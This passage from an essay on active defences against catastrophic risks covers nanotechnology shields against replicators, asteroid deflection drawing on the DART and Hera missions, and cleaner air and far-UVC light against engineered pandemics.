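This is hard to reconcile with chapter 11, where the leading force may have to stop others from catching up. The two chapters are compatible if the force needs to hold rivals back only until the shield is ready, and can do so without occupying them. But Drexler also wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, and it is difficult to see how they could avoid this while denying a nuclear-armed rival a technology it badly wanted.

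Drexler didn't think a balance of power would be stable, because with fast replicators a lag of a single day might be fatal. He thought joint development with the Soviet Union was more practical than it sounds, since engineers from both sides would share a goal and a technical language, and verifying a treaty would require contact almost as close. Still, cooperation alone could leave both sides with terrible weapons and no shield. He proposed that the democracies keep their lead, open their institutions to scrutiny, invite Soviet participation and use the time to develop shields.

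A shield would reassure rivals only if its owner could not use it to attack. Drexler gave the example of a missile defence system in space that might fire automatically, and only at very large flights of missiles, unable to tell whose they were. No general would command it day to day, and it would protect both sides, as a mountain range might. Other countries could inspect its key designs, parts and production.

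This is a serious answer to the fear that missile defences help whoever strikes first, but small attacks would still get through, and inspectors would need to be sure that nobody could later change the software. By this point Drexler had also widened his definition to cover any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". That definition describes what people hope the system will do as much as how it works, because a machine that hunts replicators could be threatening if someone else chose its targets.

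### How fast replicators could spread

Drexler gave no detailed estimate of how much warning a shield would have. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate one. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and Robert Freitas worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. For replicators with food always within reach, growth would follow a simple rule:

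Time needed = copying time × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass)

Freitas estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on other organisms would contain about 70 million atoms and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. To use up the carbon in all living things, the replicators' total mass would have to grow from about 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms to about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. The natural logarithm of that ratio is roughly 76, so this would take about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

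Travel time would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore offers little protection against a well-prepared attacker.

Freitas thought heat was a much stronger limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, so very fast growth would boil or burn the replicators' own food. To keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 27 °C, they would have to slow down after converting only 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass. From then on each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines would share the same limit on total heat output. The last doubling would take about 10 million seconds and the earlier ones together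 about the same, for a total of roughly seven months.

If the machines kept the warming to about 4 °C, near the level Freitas thought climate monitoring would detect immediately, they would take about 20 months. His table suggests that this figure covers only the last doubling, so the whole process would take longer. He concluded that satellites watching for unexplained heat would give defenders plenty of time.

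In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, the computer scientist Hal Finney (2000) found the 20-month case absurd, because people would notice the loss of a city long before they noticed the change in global temperature. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules, since plants use only 38 for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 was possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had already answered part of this objection by arguing that nobody had a design for the most efficient machines and that early ones would probably waste a lot of energy.

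One of Freitas's scenarios allows much less warning than his headline figures. Replicators that floated in the air and lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could block out the Sun about two days after the first one was released. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them when they had reached about 1 per cent of the number needed, only three and a half hours before they blocked out the Sun. More sensitive dust monitors might find them earlier.

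| Case | Main assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | Food always within reach | About 2 hours to consume the biosphere |
| Spread by wind | One release site | About a month to cover the Earth |
| Spread by wind | A million release sites | 40 minutes to cover the Earth |
| Limited by heat (Freitas) | 100 megajoules per kilogram, 27 °C | About 7 months from the start of the slowdown |
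| Limited by heat (Finney) | 10 megajoules per kilogram, 27 °C | About 3 weeks from the start of the slowdown |
| Airborne replicators | Detection at 1 per cent of full darkness | 3.5 hours of warning |

Warning is useful only if the defenders can then win. Freitas argued that they would have three advantages. They could stockpile defensive machines in advance. Those machines could concentrate on fighting, while the attackers also had to copy themselves. Destroying a complicated machine also usually takes fewer resources than building one, so the exchange ratio, as the term was used in the missile debate, would favour the defender. Freitas thought that only the first advantage, preparation, would remain fully effective once malicious replicators had stopped multiplying and started to destroy.

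To stop a replicator population from growing, the defenders need at least this much mass:

Defenders' mass = attackers' mass × (time to find and disable one attacker ÷ attackers' copying time)

Suppose replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds. If a defensive machine takes 10 seconds to find and disable one, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If it takes 1,000 seconds, they need ten times the attackers' mass. The 10 and 1,000 seconds are invented for illustration. Freitas expected the time to be short, but it includes finding the replicators, which could easily take up most of it if they are hidden.

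For this reason, his shield would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, which he calculated would take 10<sup>21</sup> microscopic robots. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use around 10 gigawatts, some 0.1 per cent of the power that people generated at the time. He imagined countering airborne replicators with machines carrying fine nets, with 88 kilograms of them ready at each of a million launch sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. The replicators might darken the sky before the sweep finished, but by then they would be shading one another and no longer growing exponentially, so the machines could catch up.

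Finney's best objection was that Freitas had paired attackers less efficient than green plants with a shield able to enter and check cells across the whole planet. Such a shield would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and the world could end long before anyone finished building it. This is the dangerous interval Drexler described, and Freitas's calculations don't show how to close it. Infrared satellites could start work without any nanotechnology, but they would only warn of an attack.

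### When the shield is the danger

Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal" because he thought they would put weapons of mass destruction under the control of an artificial intelligence that had to be infallible. That overstates what Drexler asked for, since he compared the shields to white blood cells, which need little intelligence. But the worry that a defence could attack the people it was built to protect applies to simpler machines too.

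Marlow's alternative, the "superswarm", is also an active shield, but with a different design. Tiny machines would fill the air, the oceans and the ground before any attack. Each would continuously transmit a signal that all was well. If the signals in one area weakened or stopped, the machines around it would attack, multiplying as they fought. The swarm would have no central command for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts would destroy any part that malfunctioned.

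Decentralisation protects against the capture of a headquarters, and probably against scattered faults, but not against a design fault that every machine shares. Firing extra interceptors doesn't protect against a shared fault either. Drexler suggested using several independent designs as one remedy. Freitas would also have preferred defensive machines that could not copy themselves. Such machines would do limited damage if they went wrong, but much larger stocks of them would be needed.

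Marlow acknowledged that if the superswarm went rogue on a large scale, it would do so everywhere at once and nothing could stop it. The superswarm would also arrive after the threat, so he suggested putting the first nanotechnology laboratories in remote places, each on top of a fusion warhead that would explode if anything escaped.

The computer scientist Bill Joy found any shield of the kind Freitas planned so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban on research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might build defences. Their reply is a good reason to study shields, but it doesn't show that a finished one would be safe to switch on.

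### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that manufacturing needed free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued this in a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, announced and summarised the paper in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). His early proposals had followed biology, where everything that grows must copy itself. A desktop factory could instead use tiny tools, fixed in place, to join small parts into larger ones. A tool taken out of the factory would be inert, like a light bulb out of its socket.

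Runaway replication would then require someone to add a good deal on purpose. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five abilities that a dangerous replicator must fit into one small package:

- moving through the environment
- keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
- carrying its own blueprints and the computers to read them
- breaking down whatever it finds into usable materials
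- building copies from those materials

A factory doesn't need to move around or get its materials from the natural environment. Choosing factories is therefore close to what nuclear engineers call inherent safety, and it makes the kind of accident Drexler described in 1986 very unlikely. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, as Freitas and Merkle set them out, already said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment.

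Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone could still deliberately build a dangerous replicator, but that doing so would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to try. They were more concerned about other weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract money, and they treated the problem as one of military competition and arms control. This makes a shield against gray goo much less urgent. Drexler's earlier objection to bans still applies, because an inspector would have to find something microscopic in the laboratory of someone determined to hide it.

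### Sharing control of the shield

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, kept the active shield but tried to remove the need for a leading force. They too worried more about deliberate attacks than accidents. Their shield would be a network of automated watchers that also watched one another and acted against any that malfunctioned. Anyone could examine its designs, and it would reveal information to people only when it detected something everyone had agreed in advance to treat as a warning. Several parties would switch it on at the same moment, so that no single institution had to be trustworthy.

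They hoped to design the shield in the time between being able to simulate advanced nanotechnology and being able to build it. Drexler had called this "design-ahead", and in principle it could shorten the dangerous interval. But rivals can prepare weapons in the same way. One side might be able to build before the others and strike first, and even a country that wanted peace might strike for fear that another was about to. Peterson and colleagues saw "no simple answer" to this and doubted that anyone would manage to use the time for safety.

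Simultaneous deployment would also require secure computers, since an attacker who broke into the monitoring systems would control a worldwide weapon. Peterson and colleagues thought engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but industry had been slow to adopt them because so much existing software was built on insecure foundations. They expected the most advanced nanotechnology to be decades away and considered upgrading electricity grid software far more urgent.

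## Deflecting asteroids

Asteroid deflection avoids the arms races that trouble missile defence and active shields, because no adversary can add decoys or make more asteroids in response. Astronomers can also predict an asteroid's path decades ahead. Deflection has the best physical evidence of any active safeguard against existential risk, because NASA has tried it. In September 2022 the agency crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide, and changed its orbit. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but not threaten humanity, so the test is only limited evidence that deflection would work on one large enough to do so.

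### Five steps from telescope to impact

Deflection is a triggered measure that needs five steps in order. A survey must find the asteroid, and astronomers must track it long enough to calculate whether it will hit. Governments must decide to act, engineers must build and launch a spacecraft, and the spacecraft must hit the asteroid hard enough and early enough. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), all five would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Sending several spacecraft would make the last two steps more reliable, but deflection is impossible if no one finds the asteroid.

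The survey is most complete for the largest asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reports in *The Precipice* that astronomers have found about 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and more than 99 per cent of larger ones. But they had found less than half of the tens of thousands wider than 140 metres, according to Rivkin and Cheng (2023) in *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*. *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* reports that no known asteroid threatens the Earth for at least the next century, so the danger comes mainly from objects astronomers haven't found.

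Astronomers had a real trial of the second step in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. By late January NASA estimated a more than 1 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, high enough for the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first formal warning. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, a record for an asteroid of that size or larger, and fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

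The rise did not mean that anyone had made a mistake, because an asteroid that is going to miss can look more and more dangerous until shortly before astronomers rule it out. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that the Earth covers. Suppose, for illustration, that the band is a million kilometres long and the Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside it. The chance is then about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the band to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Once the band has shrunk enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

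This complicates the third step, the decision. 2024 YR4 was moving away and would soon be too faint for telescopes on the ground to see until 2028. If the estimate had stayed at 3 per cent, governments would have had to either start a mission they probably didn't need or wait until four years before the possible impact. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. A push that fell short could have moved the impact from one country to another, so deflection can endanger people who never agreed to it, even though it coerces nobody.

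### Why a small push is enough if it comes early

To turn a direct hit into a miss, a deflection must shift the asteroid by about one Earth radius, or 6,400 kilometres. The real figure is somewhat larger, because the Earth's gravity pulls in objects that pass close by. In the simplest approximation:

Speed change needed = distance to shift ÷ time before impact

Moving 6.4 million metres in ten years (about 316 million seconds) requires a speed of about 2 centimetres per second. For comparison, NASA's test changed the speed of Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second.

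| Time before impact | Speed change needed | Multiple of the test's effect on Dimorphos |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4 millimetres per second | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 2 centimetres per second | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 20 centimetres per second | 75 |
| 4 weeks | 2.6 metres per second | About 1,000 |

Over many years, the requirement is lower than this. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun, so it arrives increasingly early or late with each lap. The total shift is roughly three times what the simple formula gives. Rahil Makadia, who led a study of the test's effect on the asteroid's orbit around the Sun, said the key was "a tiny shove many years in advance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spacecraft's impact changed asteroid's orbit around the sun in a save-the-Earth test* (2026).

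With four weeks' warning, a small change in an asteroid's speed would not have time to move it far enough off course to miss the Earth. A spacecraft launched after the warning would also arrive too late; NASA's DART spacecraft took ten months to reach its target. Even an interceptor already in place would have to change the asteroid's speed by metres per second. Many asteroids are piles of rubble held together by very weak gravity, and a push that strong would probably break them up, perhaps leaving several large pieces on course for the Earth.

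### The DART test

NASA called its mission the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) because Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, which is 730 metres across. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* explains that the mission team chose a pair so that telescopes on the ground could measure the effect of a single spacecraft. The two bodies regularly pass in front of each other as seen from Earth, and the timing of the resulting dips in their combined light shows how long each orbit takes. A change of a few millimetres per second is hard to detect in an asteroid's path around the Sun, but it soon becomes detectable in an orbit that lasts half a day.

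The 570-kilogram spacecraft hit Dimorphos head-on at about 22,500 kilometres an hour, slowing it and dropping it into a tighter, faster orbit. The team expected the spacecraft's momentum alone to shorten the orbit by roughly 7 minutes. Rock thrown off the surface would add to this, and most predictions made before the impact ranged from about 8.8 to 17 minutes, according to *Light curves and colours of the ejecta from Dimorphos*.

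NASA had set a 73-second change in orbital period as the minimum for success. Its first measurement showed that the period had shortened by 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system cannot explain the evolution* (Agrusa and Chatenet, 2025) cites a later, refined figure of 33.25 minutes.

The rock mattered because of recoil. An impact blasts debris back towards the side the spacecraft came from, which pushes the asteroid the other way. Engineers describe the gain with a momentum enhancement factor, β. For a head-on impact, with the debris flying straight back, it is:

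β = momentum the asteroid gains ÷ momentum of the spacecraft

If β is 1, the debris adds nothing. If it is 2, the debris pushes as hard as the spacecraft does.

Telescopes could measure how much Dimorphos slowed down, but calculating its change in momentum also requires its mass, which nobody knew. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives a range for β, the momentum transferred to Dimorphos divided by the momentum of the spacecraft. β would be about 2.2 at a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre and 4.9 at 3,300. The paper's best-known figure, 3.6, is for a density of 2,400, on the assumption that Dimorphos is as dense as Didymos, the asteroid it orbits.

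Newer work points to the bottom of that range. Makadia's study, *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026), used radar and timings of the pair passing in front of stars to measure the change in its path around the Sun. It found a β of 2.0 ± 0.3 and a density for Dimorphos of about 1,540 kg/m³. In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a computer model of the debris cloud until it matched images of the debris, then added up the momentum of the particles. This gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19 without assuming a mass for Dimorphos.

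The two methods differ enough that their agreement is fairly convincing. Dimorphos slowed as much as Cheng and colleagues had calculated, but it was lighter than they had assumed when they estimated β at 3.6, and the debris contributed less to the slowing. If β was about 2.1, the spacecraft's impact alone would have shortened the orbit by roughly 15 minutes, twice what the mission team expected.

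A spacecraft designed to deflect an asteroid of known mass would be about 40 per cent too light if its designers assumed a β of 3.6 and the true value were 2.1. The brightness of the debris plume would be a poor guide to the recoil. Song and colleagues found that particles less than 3 centimetres in radius accounted for nearly all of the cloud's light-scattering area but only 59 per cent of the recoil. Debris faster than a metre per second made up 4 per cent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 per cent of the recoil.

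### What Hera has found

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage. Its first close images, from November 2026, show that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across surround the pair. The rest of the surface looks much as it did before.

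The result differed from what models had suggested. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) described a simulation in which the impact reshaped the whole asteroid and left no crater. Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, called the combination of a huge crater and an almost unchanged far side surprising. According to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, he said engineers need to understand what happened to Dimorphos before they can use the technique on another asteroid.

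Hera is due to move to within about 13 kilometres in December 2026 and to release two small probes in January 2027. One of the probes will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time. The most useful measurement for deflection will be the mass of Dimorphos, which will allow a more precise estimate of β and a test of Song and colleagues' prediction that the asteroid's density is about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre.

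DART cost $330 million and Hera €360 million, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid 'crash-scene'*. Together, the two missions cost about a thousandth of what the Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would cost.

### Larger asteroids

The asteroids that could threaten humanity are probably those a kilometre or more across. Didymos is not much smaller, so the test gives some idea of how hard it would be to move one. Didymos has about 200 times the mass of Dimorphos, and the impact changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* converts this to about 370 metres a year. If the shift is simply the speed change multiplied by the warning time, moving the pair by one Earth radius would take about 350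 such impacts with fifty years' warning, or 1,700 with ten. Orbital drift might cut these numbers to a third.

Heavier and faster spacecraft would reduce them further. Many engineers would instead use a nuclear explosion near the surface, which would vaporise rock on one side and push the asteroid the other way. Nobody has tested this on an asteroid, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. The physical evidence for deflection is therefore strong for asteroids that could destroy a region but much weaker for those that could end a civilisation.

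### Moving people instead

For small impacts, evacuation and shelter are often better than deflection. The intervals for the two largest sizes in this table follow from Ord's odds per century, and the others are rough estimates of the kind that space agencies use.

| Width of asteroid | Average interval between impacts | Likely damage | Passive option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 50 to 100 years | Broken windows, injuries | Staying away from windows |
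| 60 metres | About 1,000 years | A city | Evacuating the city |
| 140 metres | 10,000 to 20,000 years | A region | Evacuating the region |
| 1 to 10 kilometres | About 600,000 years | Global, with failed harvests | Shelter and food reserves |
| More than 10 kilometres | About 150 million years | Mass extinction | Refuges, for a few people |

An asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. Nobody had seen it coming, and about 1,500 people needed medical help, mostly because of flying glass. A few minutes' warning and advice to keep away from windows would have prevented many of the injuries.

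Evacuation is also a good alternative to deflection for an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4. If telescopes or radar could follow the asteroid on its final approach, astronomers would know fairly precisely where it would hit, and people could leave. They would lose their homes, but their survival would not depend on a spacecraft working the first time.

At 140 metres, deflection probably becomes a better option than evacuation, provided the warning is long enough. An evacuation might require governments to move many millions of people, perhaps across borders, and the survivors would return to a ruined region. A deflection mission costing a few hundred million dollars looks cheap by comparison.

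If an asteroid more than a kilometre across hit Earth, evacuating the area around the impact would still save people from the blast, but dust would darken the sky worldwide and survivors would need food that did not depend on normal harvests. Deflection would be most valuable for asteroids of this size, because no one could move out of reach of the dust. However, engineers have the least evidence that they could deflect asteroids this large.

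### The deflection dilemma

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994) argued in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They thought such misuse might be more likely than a natural impact, so they supported the search for asteroids but not the early development of ways to move them.

The rarity of large impacts strengthens the objection. Ord puts the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hitting Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. For the next century he gives 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have found most of these asteroids and none of those found is on course to hit Earth. Most such impacts would probably not wipe out humanity, and he estimates the existential risk from all asteroids and comets over the next century at about 1 in a million.

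Even a perfect deflection system could therefore remove a risk of only about 1 in a million. Suppose there were a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that someone tried to use the system to destroy civilisation, and a 1 in 100 chance that such an attempt caused an existential catastrophe (both figures are invented). The risk from misuse would also be 1 in a million, and the system would bring no net benefit. A critic could therefore believe that misuse was very unlikely and still oppose building the system.

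The survey has made this argument stronger. In 1994 astronomers had found only a small share of the large asteroids, so the known odds of an impact were much closer to 1 in 6,000. By Ord's figures, the danger that a deflection system could remove has since fallen about twentyfold. A real system would remove only part of the remaining danger, since most of it comes from undiscovered objects that engineers might not have time to deflect.

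To use a deflection system as a weapon, an attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to pass fairly close to the Earth. If the system could shift an asteroid by up to ten Earth radii, the area within its reach would be 100 times that of the Earth's disc. Large asteroids would therefore pass through it about 100 times as often as they hit the Earth, or roughly once every 6,000 years. If it could shift one by 60 Earth radii, about the distance to the Moon, a large asteroid would come within reach about every 170 years. This calculation is crude, and an attacker might do better by nudging an asteroid just before it passed a planet, whose gravity would magnify the change. But it suggests that a modest deflection system would make a poor weapon, though a very powerful one might not. Hitting the Earth also requires more precise aim than missing it, because a defender can send the asteroid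 almost anywhere else.

An asteroid is also a slow weapon, because years or decades would pass between the push and the impact. In that time, the government that ordered the push might fall, and other countries might well notice soon enough to try to push the asteroid back. Astronomers measured a change of 11.7 micrometres per second in the velocity of Didymos and its moon, though they had studied the pair closely and knew exactly when the spacecraft had hit. A secret push on a faint, uncatalogued asteroid would be much harder to detect.

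Most states able to move a large asteroid could more easily use nuclear weapons, which arrive within an hour and can be aimed at a particular enemy. A kilometre-wide asteroid would ruin the attacker's harvests too. The remaining potential attackers are people who want to kill nearly everyone or who believe they could survive the disaster underground, and few of them are likely to control a space programme. This reply seems the most persuasive of the four, though when the benefit is only 1 in a million, the risk from even a very rare motive could outweigh it.

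The best response to the dilemma is to keep searching for asteroids but build powerful interceptors only after astronomers find one that is likely to hit. Waiting adds little risk while no known large asteroid threatens the Earth. Small tests such as DART can continue, because they give nobody a practical way to steer an asteroid large enough to destroy civilisation. The DART spacecraft would have to hit Didymos hundreds of times to shift it by one Earth radius.

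Comets from the outer solar system are the main exception. Astronomers may see one only a year or so before it arrives, which is probably too late to start designing a spacecraft. An interceptor kept ready for such a comet would have to be powerful enough to move a large object at short notice. That capability would also make it the most useful kind of interceptor to an attacker.

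## Clean air and protective equipment against engineered pandemics

Astronomers may have decades to prepare for an asteroid, but an engineered virus could infect millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Governments can prepare to quickly detect an outbreak, identify the pathogen and develop tests, drugs and vaccines. They can also make transmission difficult beforehand by cleaning the air in buildings and stocking good respirators. A third option is to stop people from making the pathogen.

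In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for all three strategies in the title. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble a virus from a published genome and commercially available DNA. He thought the main obstacle to an attack was that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. In his worst case, someone releases several lethal viruses at once, and the people who supply food, water and power are too ill or too frightened to work. Society might then collapse permanently, even if many people survived the viruses.

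### Reacting to an outbreak

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients fall ill with the same unusual symptoms. Laboratories can also test sewage, but most tests detect only known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new or altered pathogen. Esvelt proposes *untargeted sequencing* instead. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in sewage or air filters from airports and aircraft, and software would search for fragments that were becoming exponentially more common. They wouldn't need to know a pathogen's sequence in advance, because every pandemic pathogen has to multiply this way.

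Esvelt projected a cost of under $1 billion a year for all 328 American ports of entry, and perhaps tens of millions for a basic worldwide network. The trend becomes visible at a single airport only after a fair number of travellers have caught the pathogen, so he wants airports to share their results. A spreading fragment of DNA also doesn't show what the organism does to people, so officials might have to decide whether to act before anyone has fallen ill.

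Once scientists have the genome, they can design an mRNA vaccine within a day. Testing, manufacturing and distributing it take far longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months, and the American and G7 plans that Esvelt discusses aim for 100 days. If nothing slows the outbreak in the meantime:

Infections = starting infections × 2<sup>(days ÷ doubling time)</sup>

Suppose that 100 people have the virus when work on the vaccine begins.

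| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Infections by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33 | Nearly everyone |
| 5 days | 20 | About 105 million |
| 7 days | 14 | About 2 million |
| 10 days | 10 | About 100,000 |

Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home and survivors become immune, so the numbers in the top rows are too high. But only the first doses are ready by day 100. If distribution took another 50 days, the 100,000 infections in the bottom row would become more than 3 million.

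The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus shows that fast spread is realistic. According to Esvelt, it infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced in South Africa. He expects a virus released at several airports to spread even faster.

Rapid tests could slow an outbreak while vaccine makers work. Esvelt thinks testing everyone daily could control most pathogens, but only if the tests detect an infection before the person becomes most contagious and if most infected people then isolate. Contact tracing is easier to organise but would probably fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

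Vaccines are still worth a large investment because they protect people at home as well as at work, however the pathogen spreads. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use, although they came too late to stop the pandemic. Esvelt replies that a competent attacker could design a virus to evade any already public vaccine or drug. He supports faster vaccines but doesn't want anyone to rely on them.

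### How cleaner air could end an outbreak

Epidemiologists measure transmission by the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above one and dies out when R is below one.

Suppose that R is 3 and that half of all transmission happens in shared buildings such as offices and schools (these figures are invented). Air treatment that prevented 80 per cent of the transmission in those buildings would prevent 40 per cent of the total:

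R = 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8

The outbreak would still grow. If respirators then halved the remaining transmission, R would fall to 0.9. A thousand infected people would infect 900 others, who would infect 810, and so on until the outbreak ended:

Total infections = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000

With an R of 1.8, the same thousand people would lead to more than 10,000 infections within three rounds of transmission. Reducing R from 3 to 1.8 would still help vaccine makers a good deal. If each round takes five days, the doubling time rises from about three days to about six, so the virus doubles 17 times in 100 days instead of 32.

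Filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of live pathogen in the air. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter traps particles as a fan pulls air through it. Ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria so they can no longer infect anyone, but conventional germicidal lamps can cause skin cancer and cataracts, so people cannot safely sit in their direct light.

Far-UVC light has a wavelength of roughly 200 to 230 nanometres. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues explain in *Far-UVC light* (2018) that biological material absorbs this light too strongly for it to get through the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye. It can still penetrate viruses and bacteria because they are so small.

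*Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020) reports that doses of 1.2 and 1.7 millijoules per square centimetre inactivated 99.9 per cent of two airborne coronaviruses in the laboratory. Lamps that kept to the exposure limit of the time, about 3 millijoules per square centimetre an hour, would deliver those doses in 24 to 34 minutes. A newer American limit for skin is about 20 times higher, which would cut the time to less than two minutes.

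Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, sprayed bacteria into a chamber with a ventilation rate of three air changes an hour. With five far-UVC lamps on, the amount of live bacteria in the air settled at a level 98.4 per cent lower. That level is inversely proportional to the total rate of air cleaning, so the lamps were doing the work of about 184 extra air changes an hour:

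3 ÷ (3 + 184) = 1.6 per cent

Aircraft cabins have unusually good ventilation, with a little over 20 air changes per hour. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) tested four far-UVC ceiling lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages, and measured a 99.8 per cent fall in a live airborne mouse virus.

Far-UVC light can also start chemical reactions that produce ozone and fine particles. To study this, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues tested commercial lamps in a small conference room (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, 2025). Good ventilation would remove some of this pollution, but the lamps are most needed in poorly ventilated buildings.

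### Disappointing results in care homes

Removing viruses from the air doesn't necessarily prevent many infections. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable HEPA filters or carry on as usual. The filters went into communal rooms and up to 16 bedrooms in each home. Among 1,158 residents, those with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter and those without averaged 1.04. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The filters may therefore have prevented about a third of infections or none.

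Staff kept the filters running on nearly all days, so neglect doesn't explain the result. The filters may have been too weak. Each bedroom unit ran on its quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour, or about two air changes an hour if a bedroom is assumed to hold 30 cubic metres. Hay and colleagues doubted that residents would accept the noise and draught of anything stronger. They also suggested that most infections in care homes may spread by touch or at close range, where cleaning a whole room's air does little. This is plausible for frail people who need help with washing and dressing.

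An ultraviolet trial gave a slightly better result. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), which tested lamps in common spaces, recorded 596 infections over 211,952 bed-days. Infection rates did not differ significantly within individual study cycles, but a model of all the cycles together estimated 12.2 per cent fewer infections with the lamps. If transmission fell by the same proportion, a reproduction number of 3 would drop only to about 2.6.

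Trials of this kind probably understate what universal air treatment could do. Staff and visitors bring in infections they caught in untreated buildings, which lamps in a care home cannot prevent. Esvelt therefore suggested testing far-UVC on ships at sea, where crew members can catch infections only from one another.

In both trials, an effect of 10 or 20 per cent would be hard to tell from chance. A French trial, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, has a better design in one respect. It placed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, all switched on, but some had a hidden filter that blocked the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents could tell which were working. After the first winter, the two groups of homes swapped conditions. The second winter ended in April 2026.

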